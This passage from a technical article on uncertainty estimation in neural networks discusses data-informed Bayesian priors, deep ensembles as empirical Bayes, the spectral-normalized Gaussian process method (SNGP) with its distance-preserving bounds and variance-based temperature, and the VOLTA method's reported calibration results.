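where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, and ε is a small constant. The prior now allows very little variation in directions where the training inputs don't vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, although an ordinary network still did better on images with altered contrast.

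The accuracy of the approximation therefore matters less than what the prior assumes about directions the data don't constrain. The diversity here is also harmful, because the sampled networks differ in their unused weights and the resulting disagreement carries no information about the image. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), a position paper, interprets a deep ensemble as exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. On this view, ensembles also do well because of their prior, but this reinterpretation doesn't predict when an ensemble will be calibrated under shift.

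### Uncertainty without members

If an ensemble helps mainly by lowering confidence on unfamiliar inputs, a single network might do this directly. The best-known attempt is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020 to make a network's uncertainty reflect an input's distance from the training data.

To keep unlike inputs apart in the hidden layers, SNGP limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. A block in a ResNet computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, with c below 1, then

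(1 − c) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − x′‖

so two different inputs can't end up with the same features. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000.

SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. This gives each input a variance σ²(x) as well as logits, and the variance grows as the features move away from those of the training examples. By default, the network then divides its logits by a number that depends on this variance:

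p(y | x) ≈ softmax(z(x) / √(1 + λσ²(x)))

where λ is a constant. The denominator acts as a temperature that differs between inputs. If λσ²(x) is 3 for an unusual image, the temperature is 2, while for a familiar image with a variance near zero it stays close to 1.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* reports that SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection, both on CIFAR images and on users' requests to a conversational system, while taking about as long to run as one network. The later *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) states that the method is meant to make uncertainty depend on distance with few changes to ordinary training, not to approximate the exact Gaussian process more closely. This aim fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that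 a more exact posterior isn't necessarily more useful.

Gillis and Trappenberg rank SNGP among the strongest single-model methods in their 2026 review. They note that it doesn't capture the uncertainty between different trained solutions, which a deep ensemble samples directly. SNGP's distance-based uncertainty also can't detect a change in class frequencies when every input resembles the training data. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, a Gaussian process on frozen features was less overconfident under heavy cloud but worse calibrated on clear images. The encoders that produced those features lacked SNGP's limit on how much the network can stretch distances between inputs, so the result may not apply to the full method.

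VOLTA, another recent single-network method, compares an image's features with a learned prototype for each class and then applies temperature scaling. Ray and Srivastava (2026) report an ECE of 0.010 for VOLTA, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods, which include dropout and temperature scaling but no deep ensemble. VOLTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at most 86.4%, well below the 94% or more of most networks discussed here. Ashukha and colleagues' standard also requires fitting a separate temperature for each competitor before crediting the low ECE to the prototypes.
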